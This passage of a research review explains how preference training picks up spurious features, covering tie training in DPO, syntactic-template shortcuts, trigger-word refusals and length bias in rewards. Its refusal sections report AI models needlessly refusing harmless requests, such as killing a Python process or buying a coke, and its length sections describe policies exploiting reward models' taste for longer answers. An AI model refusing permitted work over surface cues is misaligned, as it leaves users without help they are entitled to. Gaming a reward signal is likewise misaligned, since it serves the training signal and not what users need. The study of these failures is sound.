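Sometimes the data cannot separate the features at all. In a reward-model demonstration by Moya and colleagues, the simulated raters ignore the spurious feature, yet its weight does not vanish with more data. In the comparisons they list, the spurious feature always changes by the same amount as one of the causal features, so the labels determine only the sum of the two weights, as in the toy dataset where every correct answer had five words. The theorem does not cover this case because it requires the features to vary at least partly independently.

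Developers can also create spurious weight by taking every chosen answer from one model and every rejected answer from another. Curci and colleagues compared DPO training curves on such data with curves on answers from a pool of models, using the same prompts and a comparable difference in quality between chosen and rejected answers. The curves differed substantially, which they take as evidence that the policy was learning signals specific to the two models.

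In one linear experiment, labels depended only on the causal features, and the correlation was reversed at test time. Accuracy still levelled off just below chance as the number of pairs grew to 50,000, which remains hard to explain. The researchers capped the total size of the weights, and a cap can favour spreading weight across correlated features. But if causal and spurious features have the same scale, the cap alone should leave accuracy above chance, so something else in the set-up must have contributed.

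Moya and colleagues present DPO as a setting where models generalize wrongly even when the objective is correctly specified. The hotel experiment supports this, since its labels came from the true utility. Clean labels still help, because removing rater bias completely removes one source of spurious weight. If the remaining choices follow the Bradley-Terry model on features that the policy can represent, and the pairs vary enough to separate those features, training for long enough should leave no new spurious weight. Real preference data are unlikely to meet all of these conditions, but developers can work on each of them.

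### How tie training works

Moya and colleagues' remedy is tie training, which adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in spurious features and picks the winner of each pair at random. The DPO loss function stays the same. If the policy gives one answer in a tie a lead of 1 because of its spurious features, its loss is 0.313 when that answer is picked as the winner and 1.313 when the other is. The average, 0.813, is higher than the 0.693 it would get by treating the two answers equally. Training therefore pushes the lead towards zero, which it can do only by changing the spurious weights.

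In the equation, random labels mean that ties add nothing to μ. They add to Σ only in the entries for spurious features. If half of the pairs in the worked example are ties with a spurious variance of 1, the mixed averages are

Σ = [[0.5, 0.25], [0.25, 1]] and μ = (0.2, 0.15)

Adding ties raises the causal weight from 0.333 to 0.371, closer to the 0.4 it would have if the spurious feature did not exist, and lowers the spurious weight from 0.133 to 0.057. The average lead drops slightly under the training correlation, from 0.347 to 0.331, but rises from 0.187 to 0.263 when the correlation reverses. When the channels cancel, adding ties does no harm, since the weights stay at 0.4 and zero.

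For a share α of ordinary pairs, with spurious variance λ in those pairs and s² in the ties, the spurious weight shrinks at least to the fraction

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)s²)

of its former size. In the example this bound is one half, and the actual fraction is 0.43. The formula assumes that all spurious features have equal, uncorrelated variances. The proof also needs a technical condition, which rules out ties that strengthen the term driving the spurious weight. Exact equality is not necessary. In linear simulations, ties with small differences in causal features still worked, as long as the spurious differences were much larger.

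Using ties for a quarter of the training pairs raised the neural network's accuracy under reversed correlations from about 25% to about 70%, without lowering its accuracy on data like the training set. The benefit appeared only with larger training sets, because estimation error hides it when there are few pairs.

In the hotel experiment, making ties just 10% of the data produced about half of the gain seen at 50%. Accuracy in the reversed test averaged 64.1% over five runs without ties. It rose by 11.4 points at 10% ties, or about 560 ties alongside the 5,000 ordinary pairs, and reached 86.4% at 50%. Some of the improvement could have come from training on more pairs. The low-contrast ties control for this because they added the same amount of data. They raised accuracy to 76.9%, compared with 86.7% for high-contrast ties, so roughly 10 points came from the contrast itself. Moya and colleagues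 think that random labels on nearly equal hotels acted as a weak regularizer, which would explain the rest.

### Making ties from natural data

The researchers could build these ties because they had written the utility formula and knew which features it ignored. They describe making ties at scale as an open problem. If developers suspect a particular feature, they can edit an answer to change only that feature. Otherwise, they can try pairings across prompts that vary many features at once.

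Even a simple edit can change how useful a response is. One illustration in the paper treats a short hotel recommendation and a longer version "with detailed amenities list" as equally useful. A traveller who wants to know about amenities would find the longer version more useful, and training on the pair would teach the policy to disregard that useful information.

Ties can correct a bias only if whoever identifies them does not share it, so asking raters to identify ties brings back the gap between approval and intent. The biased raters in the worked example value the causal feature 2.5 times as much as the spurious one, so they see a tie when one answer leads by 1 on the causal feature and trails by 2.5 on the spurious feature. The policy trained on their choices already gives those two answers equal scores, so adding any number of such ties leaves its weights at 0.333 and 0.133.

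*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a LessWrong post by a member of the team, discusses alternatives to tie training. Developers could look closely at each near-tie and label the better answer, but spurious features are especially likely to influence such close judgements. They could also build pairs in which the better answer has less of the spurious feature, as counterfactual data augmentation does. This works only for features that they can name, and too many such pairs would make the policy averse to the feature, whereas tie training stops changing the spurious weight once it reaches zero.

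*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) always labels ties against the style that wins in the ordinary pairs, rather than by coin toss, and weights them so that the average difference in style is zero overall. The equilibrium equation implies that this overcorrects when style is correlated with a causal feature. In the worked example where half the pairs are ties, it would give a spurious weight of −0.114.

Evidence from natural ties is less encouraging. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, note that the developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs of similar answers before DPO, and their own results support the practice. They generated 32 translations of each sentence, then paired the best with the worst as a clear preference and the two with the closest scores as a tie. Adding the ties to ordinary DPO worsened translations and, in a similar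 experiment, summaries. Versions of DPO that allow for ties avoided this decline. These experiments test tie training only indirectly, because Chen and colleagues always labelled the slightly higher-scoring answer as the winner and did not select ties whose answers differed in spurious features. But the results suggest that ties can harm performance on real tasks in ways that would not show up in the hotel experiment, which used a 1-billion-parameter model and synthetic data.

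## Sentence patterns and trigger words: shortcuts taken from the prompt

Training can also teach a model to rely on spurious features of the prompt. A feature is spurious if changing it alone would not change which answer serves the user. For example, a question's grammar may show which dataset it came from, and the word "kill" may appear mostly in requests that the model should refuse. A model that relies on such features can misread an ordinary request.

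### Syntactic templates and domains

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied grammar as a cue of this kind. A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech that recurs in the training data, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. A domain is a subject area, such as geography or cuisine. The paper calls a template spuriously predictive in a domain when the template is much more common there than in the whole dataset.

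Their main example is the question "Where is Paris located?", with the answer "France". They ask the question in five versions to find out what a model is responding to.

| Version | Meaning and template | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | As in training | Where is Paris located? |
| Synonym | Same meaning, same template | Whereabouts is Paris situated? |
| Antonym | Meaning reversed or broken, same template | Where is Paris undefined? |
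| Disfluent | Random words, same template | Quickly sit Paris clouded? |
| Paraphrase | Same meaning, different template | Can you tell me where to find Paris? |

A model that answers "France" to the antonym or disfluent question, as the researchers report for "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", may be relying on the template. But a model that has memorized that Paris goes with France would give the same answer whatever words surround the name. The researchers therefore also put the same names into a template from another domain. A model that has memorized the pair should do as well as before, while one that has tied the template to a domain should do worse.

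### One template for each relation

In a controlled test, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts. Each fact connects a subject to an object through one of 17 relations, such as country or genre. They treated each relation as a domain and gave it a single template of its own, which appeared in every example of that relation but, on average, in only about 6% of the whole dataset.

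The country template, for instance, reads "[subject] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", and the model must supply the object. The table lists accuracy with the training template first, then with another domain's template.

| Version | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
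| Antonym | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

With exact wording, accuracy fell by 41 to 54 points when the template came from another domain, and the largest model lost the most. Versions without instruction training lost 45 to 57 points. With antonyms, where a high score is a failure, the models gave the trained answer about 90% of the time even though the sentence was supposed to deny the connection, so the familiar pattern seems to have overridden the meaning.

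However, some of the antonym prompts are less contradictory than they look. In the one for the country relation, the subject is perceived "to lack a superficial detachment with" the object, which is close to being connected with it. Another example, in which the subject "rarely connects to" the object, does reverse the meaning.

The low scores for the disfluent versions are a bigger problem for the researchers' explanation. If the sequence of parts of speech were enough, random words in the same sequence should have worked nearly as well as synonyms, but they scored at most 0.24 in the trained domain. The answer "France" to a nonsense question is therefore not typical of this experiment. Zewe overstates this result in *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, an MIT news story about the work, by saying that models often answered correctly even when the question was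 complete nonsense. The models may have learned the positions of small words. The exact, synonym and antonym versions of the country template all contain "is", "to" and "a" in the same places, while the disfluent version begins "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze".

The design is also extreme, because each relation had only one template, while real questions about geography come in many forms. The researchers kept the wording neutral to avoid revealing the relation, so the template was the only sign of what the model should supply. One test prompt used the template for the relation "instance of" and mentioned a fundamental association "linking Catalonia with its corresponding". The model continued with "province", which the researchers counted as wrong because they expected "Spain". But "province" is a sensible way to finish that sentence, and it is the kind of answer that training had taught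 for that template. Part of the drop across domains therefore comes from models following the only clue available.

Memorized facts probably account for some of the remaining accuracy, since OLMo-2 had already been trained on trillions of tokens before this fine-tuning. The experiment shows that a model can learn to use a sentence pattern to identify a domain, but it can't show how much a model would rely on the pattern when the question makes clear what the user wants.

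### Tests on existing models

The researchers then tested existing models on tasks from FLAN v2, a collection built by inserting examples into fixed templates. They did not know how often each model had seen each combination of example and template, so they inferred it from performance. If a model answered an example correctly with a template's exact wording, they counted that template as in-domain for the example, and the other templates as cross-domain. The table shows accuracy on the synonym version, first in-domain and then cross-domain.

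| Model | Sentiment of tweets | Whether one sentence implies another | News summaries | Common-sense judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.61 → 0.46 | 0.53 → 0.36 | 0.33 → 0.10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.53 → 0.22 | 0.47 → 0.30 | 0.78 → 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.44 → 0.21 | 0.81 → 0.38 | 0.80 → 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.84 → 0.81 | – | – |

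Three of the four models lost accuracy on every task. Results for the other prompt versions were less consistent. On antonym prompts, GPT-4o mini barely changed on tweets (0.50 to 0.44) and improved across domains on news summaries (0.47 to 0.70). GPT-4o stayed nearly the same on common-sense judgements (0.67 to 0.68).

Shaib and colleagues attribute Llama 4's steady scores on the implication task to memorized examples. This explanation doesn't fit very well, because the model's in-domain accuracy was 0.84 with synonyms but 0.53 with antonyms, and a memorized answer should stay the same with both. The scores fit a model that has learned the task reasonably well at least as well as they fit memorization.

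The sorting method probably produced some of the drops by itself. If a template is merely confusing, a model will tend to get both the exact and synonym versions wrong. The test would then record a cross-domain drop even if the template's frequency in training had no effect. The samples may also have been very small. Llama 4's four in-domain scores on tweets are 0.33, 0.67, 0.83 and 0.50, all multiples of one sixth, as they would be if each came from six examples.

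OLMo-2 is the only one of these models that the researchers could confirm was trained on the two main tasks, tweets and implication. By their criteria, a model that relies on a syntactic shortcut should score high in-domain on antonym and disfluent prompts. OLMo-2 scored 0.46 and 0.15 on these for tweets, and 0.35 and 0.33 for implication, where guessing among the three labels would score 0.33. The model seems to rely more on familiar words than on grammar. The FLAN tests are therefore decent evidence that phrasing affects accuracy, but weak evidence that parts of speech are the reason.

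Shaib and colleagues also found that learned sentence patterns can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests. They did not test a remedy, though Zewe reports that they want to study adding more varied templates to training data.

### Questions about inventors

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer case, tracing a sentence-pattern shortcut to particular training examples. It studies Tülu 3, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 whose developers published the training data. About 11,000 prompts in that data teach the model to push back when a user is wrong, and about 250 of these ask about inventions that never happened, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?". When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, the finished model may wrongly answer that he didn't.

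Here the user says exactly what they want, and the form of the question has no bearing on whether the invention is real. The researchers also tested the cause by training models on different mixtures of examples. Removing questions about false inventions made the models deny true ones less often, and so did adding questions about true inventions with correct answers. All the models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so these changes did not remove the behaviour the developers wanted.

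Layout can also act as a cue. Tülu 3's training data include tasks that ask for short answers and use headings such as "Context:". Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in this style without asking for a short answer. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, often a single word with no working, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The accuracy of Qwen2, a model from a different developer, hardly changed, so the new layout probably hadn't made the questions harder.

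### Refusing to kill a process

Alarming words are more informative than layout. Requests that contain "kill" are more likely than most to be dangerous, so there is some reason to examine them closely. But a model that refuses because of the word alone serves the user badly.

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic test of this problem in *XSTest*. They wrote 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, then edited them slightly to produce 200 unsafe counterparts. For example, they changed killing "a Python process" (stopping a running program) to killing "a person". These are close to counterfactual pairs, except that the edit changes the user's intent and leaves the alarming word in place.

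Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt (standing instructions that precede the conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. It mistook "Where can I buy a can of coke?" for a request for drugs. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14%, so fine-tuning was not the only cause. A Mistral model fully refused only 0.8% of the safe questions, but it also fully refused only 23.5% of the unsafe ones. GPT-4 came closest to what a user would want, fully refusing 6.4% of the safe questions and 97.5% of the unsafe ones.

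Röttger and colleagues suspected that words like "killing" had appeared almost entirely in unsafe requests during safety fine-tuning. They could not check this because Meta had not published the data, but the SFT loss makes it plausible. Suppose 98 of every 100 training prompts containing "kill" are paired with a refusal. A model that uses only that word minimises its loss by refusing 98% of such prompts. Using the rest of the sentence as well would lower the loss mostly on the other two prompts.

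Harmless phrases can become refusal triggers too. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) gives the example of a user asking for help creating a fake testimonial video. The request is deceptive, but the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video" are harmless, and the training example pairs the whole sentence with a refusal.

To test this, they took harmful requests from a safety dataset and had GPT-4o remove the harm while keeping everything else. For example, instructions for breaking into a filing cabinet became instructions for opening one legally. An "uncensored" Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of these cleaned requests before safety training. After SFT on only harmful requests and refusals, it refused all of them, though a model that has seen only refusals may refuse everything. When the training data also included ordinary harmless examples, the model refused 71% of the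 cleaned requests, but only 45% of loose rewrites that dropped some of the original details. The model was more likely to refuse harmless requests that closely resembled the harmful training data.

### How common needless refusals are now

Newer models vary widely in how often they refuse harmless prompts. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models on OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts that look risky, along with some harmful ones. The models refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of the harmless prompts. A word for a social group could be enough to cause a refusal. When a user wrote that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model refused to respond on the grounds that its answer might seem discriminatory.

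The same models' rates of needless refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). A model can do well on both: a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model needlessly refused 0.80% of the harmless prompts and complied harmfully with 0.16% of the harmful ones. But reducing one rate may still affect the other. Anthropic reports that its Claude Sonnet 5 model refuses malicious requests in the company's coding tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refuses needlessly more often.

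Measured refusal rates also depend on the test. In *aiXamine* (2026), which ran four tests of needless refusal, the open models GPT-120B and GPT-20B did notably badly on OR-Bench but well on the other three. Average rates can also hide shortcuts that a targeted search would find. The LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that in Anthropic's own evaluation, Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05% of harmless requests and Opus 4.5 refused 0.23%. Murray and colleagues used a program that repeatedly writes new prompts with the traits of those that caused the worst failures so far. All 75 of the final prompts for Sonnet 4.5 produced needless refusals, compared with 1% for Opus 4.5, the reverse of the order in Anthropic's evaluation.

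In one case, a request for a PHP function mentioned vouchers and invoices, and Sonnet 4.5 refused, warning that the request was dangerous and probably illegal. The search was designed to find failures, so its percentages do not estimate how often users meet them. But for most of the behaviours the researchers searched for, reworded prompts still failed tens of percent of the time, so the failures did not depend on one exact wording.

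Some refusals in deployed systems come from other parts of the system rather than the fine-tuned model. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. The judge models classed nearly all of the Claude refusals as safety policy, and the researchers think the service through which they accessed the Claude models was mainly responsible. Anthropic says separate classifiers around its Fable 5.1 model still block some harmless uses as a precaution. Refusal rates measured on deployed systems therefore can't simply be attributed to fine-tuning shortcuts.

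### Harmless examples that contain the triggers

Developers already mix harmless requests into safety training, but general requests may not contain the phrases that have become triggers. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general examples with 248 they made by making the harmful training requests harmless. The table gives results in percent for SFT on the uncensored Llama 3 model.

| Test | Before safety training | With general examples | With matched examples |
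|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
| School mathematics problems refused | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| Harmful requests not refused | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The matched examples worked much better with about a ninetieth of the data. Like the pair with the short correct answer "Mercury." in the toy dataset, they contain the suspicious feature but call for the opposite response. Closeness was important. With looser rewrites, refusals of everyday requests rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%, while the share of harmful requests that the model failed to refuse fell to about 4%.

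Even with the remedy, the model refused more harmless requests than before safety training, including most of the OR-Bench prompts, and it complied with more harmful requests than the model trained with general examples. The researchers counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, which misses polite evasions.

*FalseReject* (2025) applies a similar idea on a larger scale, with 16,000 harmless queries that look toxic and example answers that include reasoning about the context. Fine-tuning on this data substantially reduced needless refusals in models that do not write out their reasoning before answering.

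Unnecessary refusals can also be reduced without retraining. In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) identified the words that most influenced a refusal, then told the model to ignore them, rephrased the prompt or reduced the model's attention to them. These changes led Llama models to answer more safe prompts, but the researchers warn that they can also weaken protection against unsafe ones. For example, ignoring the word "kill" can help a model answer a question about a computer process, but can also make it miss the danger in a question about a person.

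## Answer length: why reward models favoured it and what a length penalty changed

Features of an answer can mislead training, as trigger words in a prompt can, and researchers have studied length the most. Models usually write longer answers after RLHF than before it. Several teams had noticed this by 2023, but most dismissed it as a quirk of the training algorithm. Longer answers are a fault only if the extra words don't help the user, so researchers studying length bias have also had to ask whether length is spurious.

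### Where the reward came from

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the reward gained in RLHF came from longer answers. They trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters on three datasets, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF at the time. WebGPT contains long answers to general questions, labelled by human raters. Stack contains technical questions from StackExchange websites, with upvotes as labels. RLCD contains conversations that were labelled automatically, because the worse answers came from a model given instructions such as to be unhelpful.

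To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers grouped answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each bin before and after RLHF. On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bins, so nearly all of the gain came from longer answers.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, SFT → RLHF | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
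| Share of reward gain within length bins | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against SFT, learned reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against SFT, length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate against SFT, longest of eight SFT answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The shares for WebGPT and Stack are rough because few length bins contained answers from both before and after training. In runs with a stronger KL penalty, the share within bins was 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. Binning by length also doesn't separate padding from content, so if a longer answer scores higher because it contains more information, the calculation still counts that gain as due to length.

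Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which is highest when an answer has exactly L tokens. They set L to 156 on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. Policies trained on this formula did about as well against the SFT model as policies trained on the learned reward, which suggests that policies learned little from the reward models beyond how long an answer should be.

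A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, judged these comparisons and may have favoured long answers, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the longest of eight SFT answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the difference. Repetitive filler would move the policy far from the SFT model, so the policy may have had to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive. Without the KL penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate was 53%.

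The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly, yet the reward models' scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. Rebalancing the WebGPT data, so that the chosen answer was shorter as often as it was longer, changed the correlation from 0.72 to −0.13. It also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. The size of this loss is uncertain, because another team lost only 3.2 points with the same method and dataset, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). On RLCD, rebalancing hardly reduced the correlation. A form of data augmentation worked better, lowering the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 on the three datasets with no loss of accuracy.

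Changes to the reinforcement learning stage also shortened answers, but never to the SFT model's length, and the final reward was always lower. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward prevented training from progressing on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, it cut the average answer from 94 to 72 tokens, and the shorter answers won 44% of comparisons with answers from ordinary RLHF.

### A length term in DPO

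DPO also lengthens answers, although it has no separate reward model to correct. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) used two datasets. Chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, compared with 37.9 and 35.2 in a dataset of Reddit summaries. A model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained with DPO on these data, wrote answers about twice as long on average. Much of this increase fell outside the range of the training data. DPO's implicit reward, β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)], correlated only weakly with length on the training pairs but substantially on the trained policy's own answers.

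Park and colleagues subtract α points per token from the RLHF objective, where |y| is the number of tokens in answer y:

average of r(x, y) − α|y| − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The best policy is then proportional to π₀(y | x) · e^((r(x, y) − α|y|)/β). Solving for r and substituting it into the Bradley-Terry formula, as in the derivation of ordinary DPO, gives

loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)] − β log [π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)] + α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|) )

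The last term has the right sign even though it adds to the lead of a chosen answer that is longer. The policy cannot change this term, which already accounts for part of the rater's choice and so leaves less for the policy to learn. For dialogue, the value used for α is 0.01. If the policy has not yet moved from the reference model and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer, the term is 1 and the pair pushes on the policy with a weight of 0.27. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73. In ordinary DPO, both weights would be 0.5.

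If raters score an answer by its quality plus α points per token, a length penalty of α per token cancels that bias exactly. The best policy is then the one that ordinary DPO would produce from raters who cared only about quality. A larger penalty also discourages length that users want.

With the penalty, answers stayed much closer to the SFT model's length. Park and colleagues report win rates, judged by GPT-4, close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries. However, they got these figures by comparing penalized runs at a low β with unpenalized runs at β = 0.5 that happened to produce answers of the same length. At the same β, they found a slight improvement on dialogue and a slight decline on summaries, and called neither significant.

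Lamparth and colleagues disagree about the summaries, estimating that the penalty lowered the win rate at β = 0.05 from about 56% to about 45%, a significant drop. Part of the drop may come from the judge, GPT-4, which tends to choose longer answers. Each setting also had only one training run. The penalty left some of the length bias in place. In 11 of 12 penalized settings, length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in the implicit reward on the policy's own answers.

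*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) offers more favourable evidence for reducing the weight on length. It changes how DPO calculates the likelihood of long answers, and the resulting models wrote answers 10% to 40% shorter while performing better, especially on reasoning. Ordinary DPO had apparently given length too much weight in those settings.

### Correcting the evaluation

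The same bias affects the tests that developers use to compare models. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline, and developers could raise their win rate by making answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Liang and Hashimoto, 2024) corrects the scores for length. *RainbowPO* (2024) describes the method as a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The corrected win rate is the average prediction with the length difference set to zero.

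The correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two answers, from 0.93 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the raw scores gave length more weight than human voters do. It is weaker evidence that the corrected scores measure what users need, because Arena voters also tend to favour longer answers.

The control is also incomplete. Lamparth and colleagues cite a test in which one model was told to write answers of different lengths, and its corrected win rate still varied between 23% and 29%. Some of that variation may be legitimate, since a shorter answer may leave out something useful. A regression on length can't separate this loss from the judge's preference for long answers.

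### Whether length is spurious

Length is spurious by the strict definition, but Lamparth and colleagues collect evidence that it is sometimes a sign of useful content. Hu and colleagues found that reward scores rose with length when the added tokens carried real information. Bu and colleagues tested rebalanced data and a reward model that scores length and quality separately. Both methods reduced the correlation with length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer answer.

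Extra length seems to raise reward only up to a point. Zhao and colleagues found that reward levelled off beyond roughly 100 tokens, as it would if later tokens added less information. That threshold surely depends on the reward model and the task. In Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT experiment, training lengthened the policy's responses to 230 tokens.

Other findings suggest that models sometimes add qualifications and elaboration when they are unsure, and that these longer answers tend to be worse. Mahmoud and colleagues had judges compare a model before and after reinforcement learning that had lengthened its answers. The judges rated the trained model 1.07 points higher on completeness, on a seven-point scale, but lower on factual correctness, relevance, conciseness and overall quality. That result comes from a single training run.

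Choosing the longest of eight SFT answers raised the win rate to 57% on technical questions but did not raise it on WebGPT, so a fixed penalty per token cannot suit both. Bu and colleagues therefore let the weight on length depend on the prompt. A GPT-4o judge preferred the resulting policy in 37% of cases and a policy trained on an uncorrected reward model in 28%, with the rest presumably ties. The prompt-dependent policy's answers were also shorter, at 228 tokens compared with 261. This is a single run without reported uncertainty, but it supports treating length as useful for some requests and not others.

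### Shorter answers and more wrong answers

Even a penalty that shortens answers as intended can have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues trained a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, which could already follow instructions, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This form of reinforcement learning samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The training reward was

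reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens)/100

With λ at 8, an answer 50 tokens longer loses 4 points. The researchers used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each. They then measured accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions without answer options. On TriviaQA, the model also stated the probability that its answer was right.

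| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Training without a penalty barely changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes at λ = 8. Stated confidence also became less informative. The chance that a random correct answer had higher stated confidence than a random wrong one fell from 72% to 65%.

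Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as *reward bias substitution*, in which correcting one bias shifts the pressure of training onto another. Their explanation is plausible because other studies have found that reward models score the same answer higher when it states higher confidence, and that they may score a hedged correct answer below a confident wrong one. Hedging adds words, so training with a length penalty further favours dropping it.

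However, the rise in confidence is small. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, 15 of which came from the fall in accuracy. The experiment does not show why a model that sounds slightly more confident would answer so many more trivia questions wrongly. The researchers did not test whether the trained policies earned more reward by expressing confidence, or measure how often the model declined to answer.

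The size of the penalty matters as well. Unpenalized training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens. A penalty of λ = 4 brought them back to about their original length, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish clearly from chance. The clear damage appeared at λ = 8, where answers became 22 tokens shorter than before training. The result is therefore better evidence against making answers shorter than they were before training than against cancelling the growth that RLHF causes.

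The demonstration used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, with training limited to 600 steps and answers to 256 tokens. The four seeds at λ = 8 gave a wide 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy, from 0.29 to 0.52. The researchers did not measure the quality of the shortened answers to ordinary prompts, so it is unclear how users would have judged the trained models, and those who wanted brevity may have got better answers.

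In related experiments on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Miao and colleagues applied a length penalty during PPO, and the policy's win rate still declined late in training. They attributed the decline to excessively cautious refusals. But they only gave examples and did not measure whether the policy refused more often than an unpenalized one, so it isn't clear that the penalty caused the refusals.

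### Why a correction depends on the data

Lamparth and colleagues describe a general form of correction that covers many published methods approximately. Let φ₁ be an answer's length, φ₂ its expressed confidence, and so on for other measurable features. On a fixed set of test answers, find the weights that best approximate the reward model's score r̃:

r̃ ≈ g₁φ₁ + g₂φ₂ + …

The weight gᵢ is the reward's *linear reliance* on feature i. To remove length, subtract its estimated contribution:

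corrected reward = r̃ − g₁φ₁

This operation is called a projection. Refitting the weights on the same answers gives length a weight of exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged. A developer who checks the correction on those answers will therefore always find that it worked.

The corrected reward may still depend on length for answers outside the test set, because a real reward model is not a weighted sum of a few features. Suppose that the reward rises by 0.02 points per token up to 100 tokens and then stays flat. If every test answer has fewer than 100 tokens, the estimated reliance is 0.02 points per token, and subtracting it removes the effect of length on those answers. But if the policy writes answers of 200 to 300 tokens, where the original reward did not depend on length, the corrected reward gives an answer of 300 tokens 2 points less than an equally good one of 200.

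Lamparth and colleagues found a similar failure when they retested a published correction that fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. They applied it to five reward models, each used to pick the best of 64 answers to a prompt. With all prompts pooled, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but among answers to the same prompt it rose from 0.103 to 0.116. Only the second figure matters for picking an answer, because the candidates all answer the same prompt.

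The correction had mostly small practical effects. Win rates against the uncorrected reward models ranged from 48.2% to 51.2%, although one reward model's accuracy at picking solutions to school mathematics problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Another method, which removes a direction associated with length from the reward model's activations, improved the win rate for four of the five models. Lamparth and Fein had helped develop that method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

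### An example with length and confidence

A correction can also redirect training when the reward is exactly a weighted sum. Suppose the reward is length plus confidence, each measured in standard deviations from the reference model's average. Suppose also that the two have a correlation of −0.5 among that model's answers, because hedged answers are longer.

If the features follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, and the reward gives them weights a and b, the best policy from the RLHF formula has these averages:

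length = (a + ρb)/β and confidence = (b + ρa)/β

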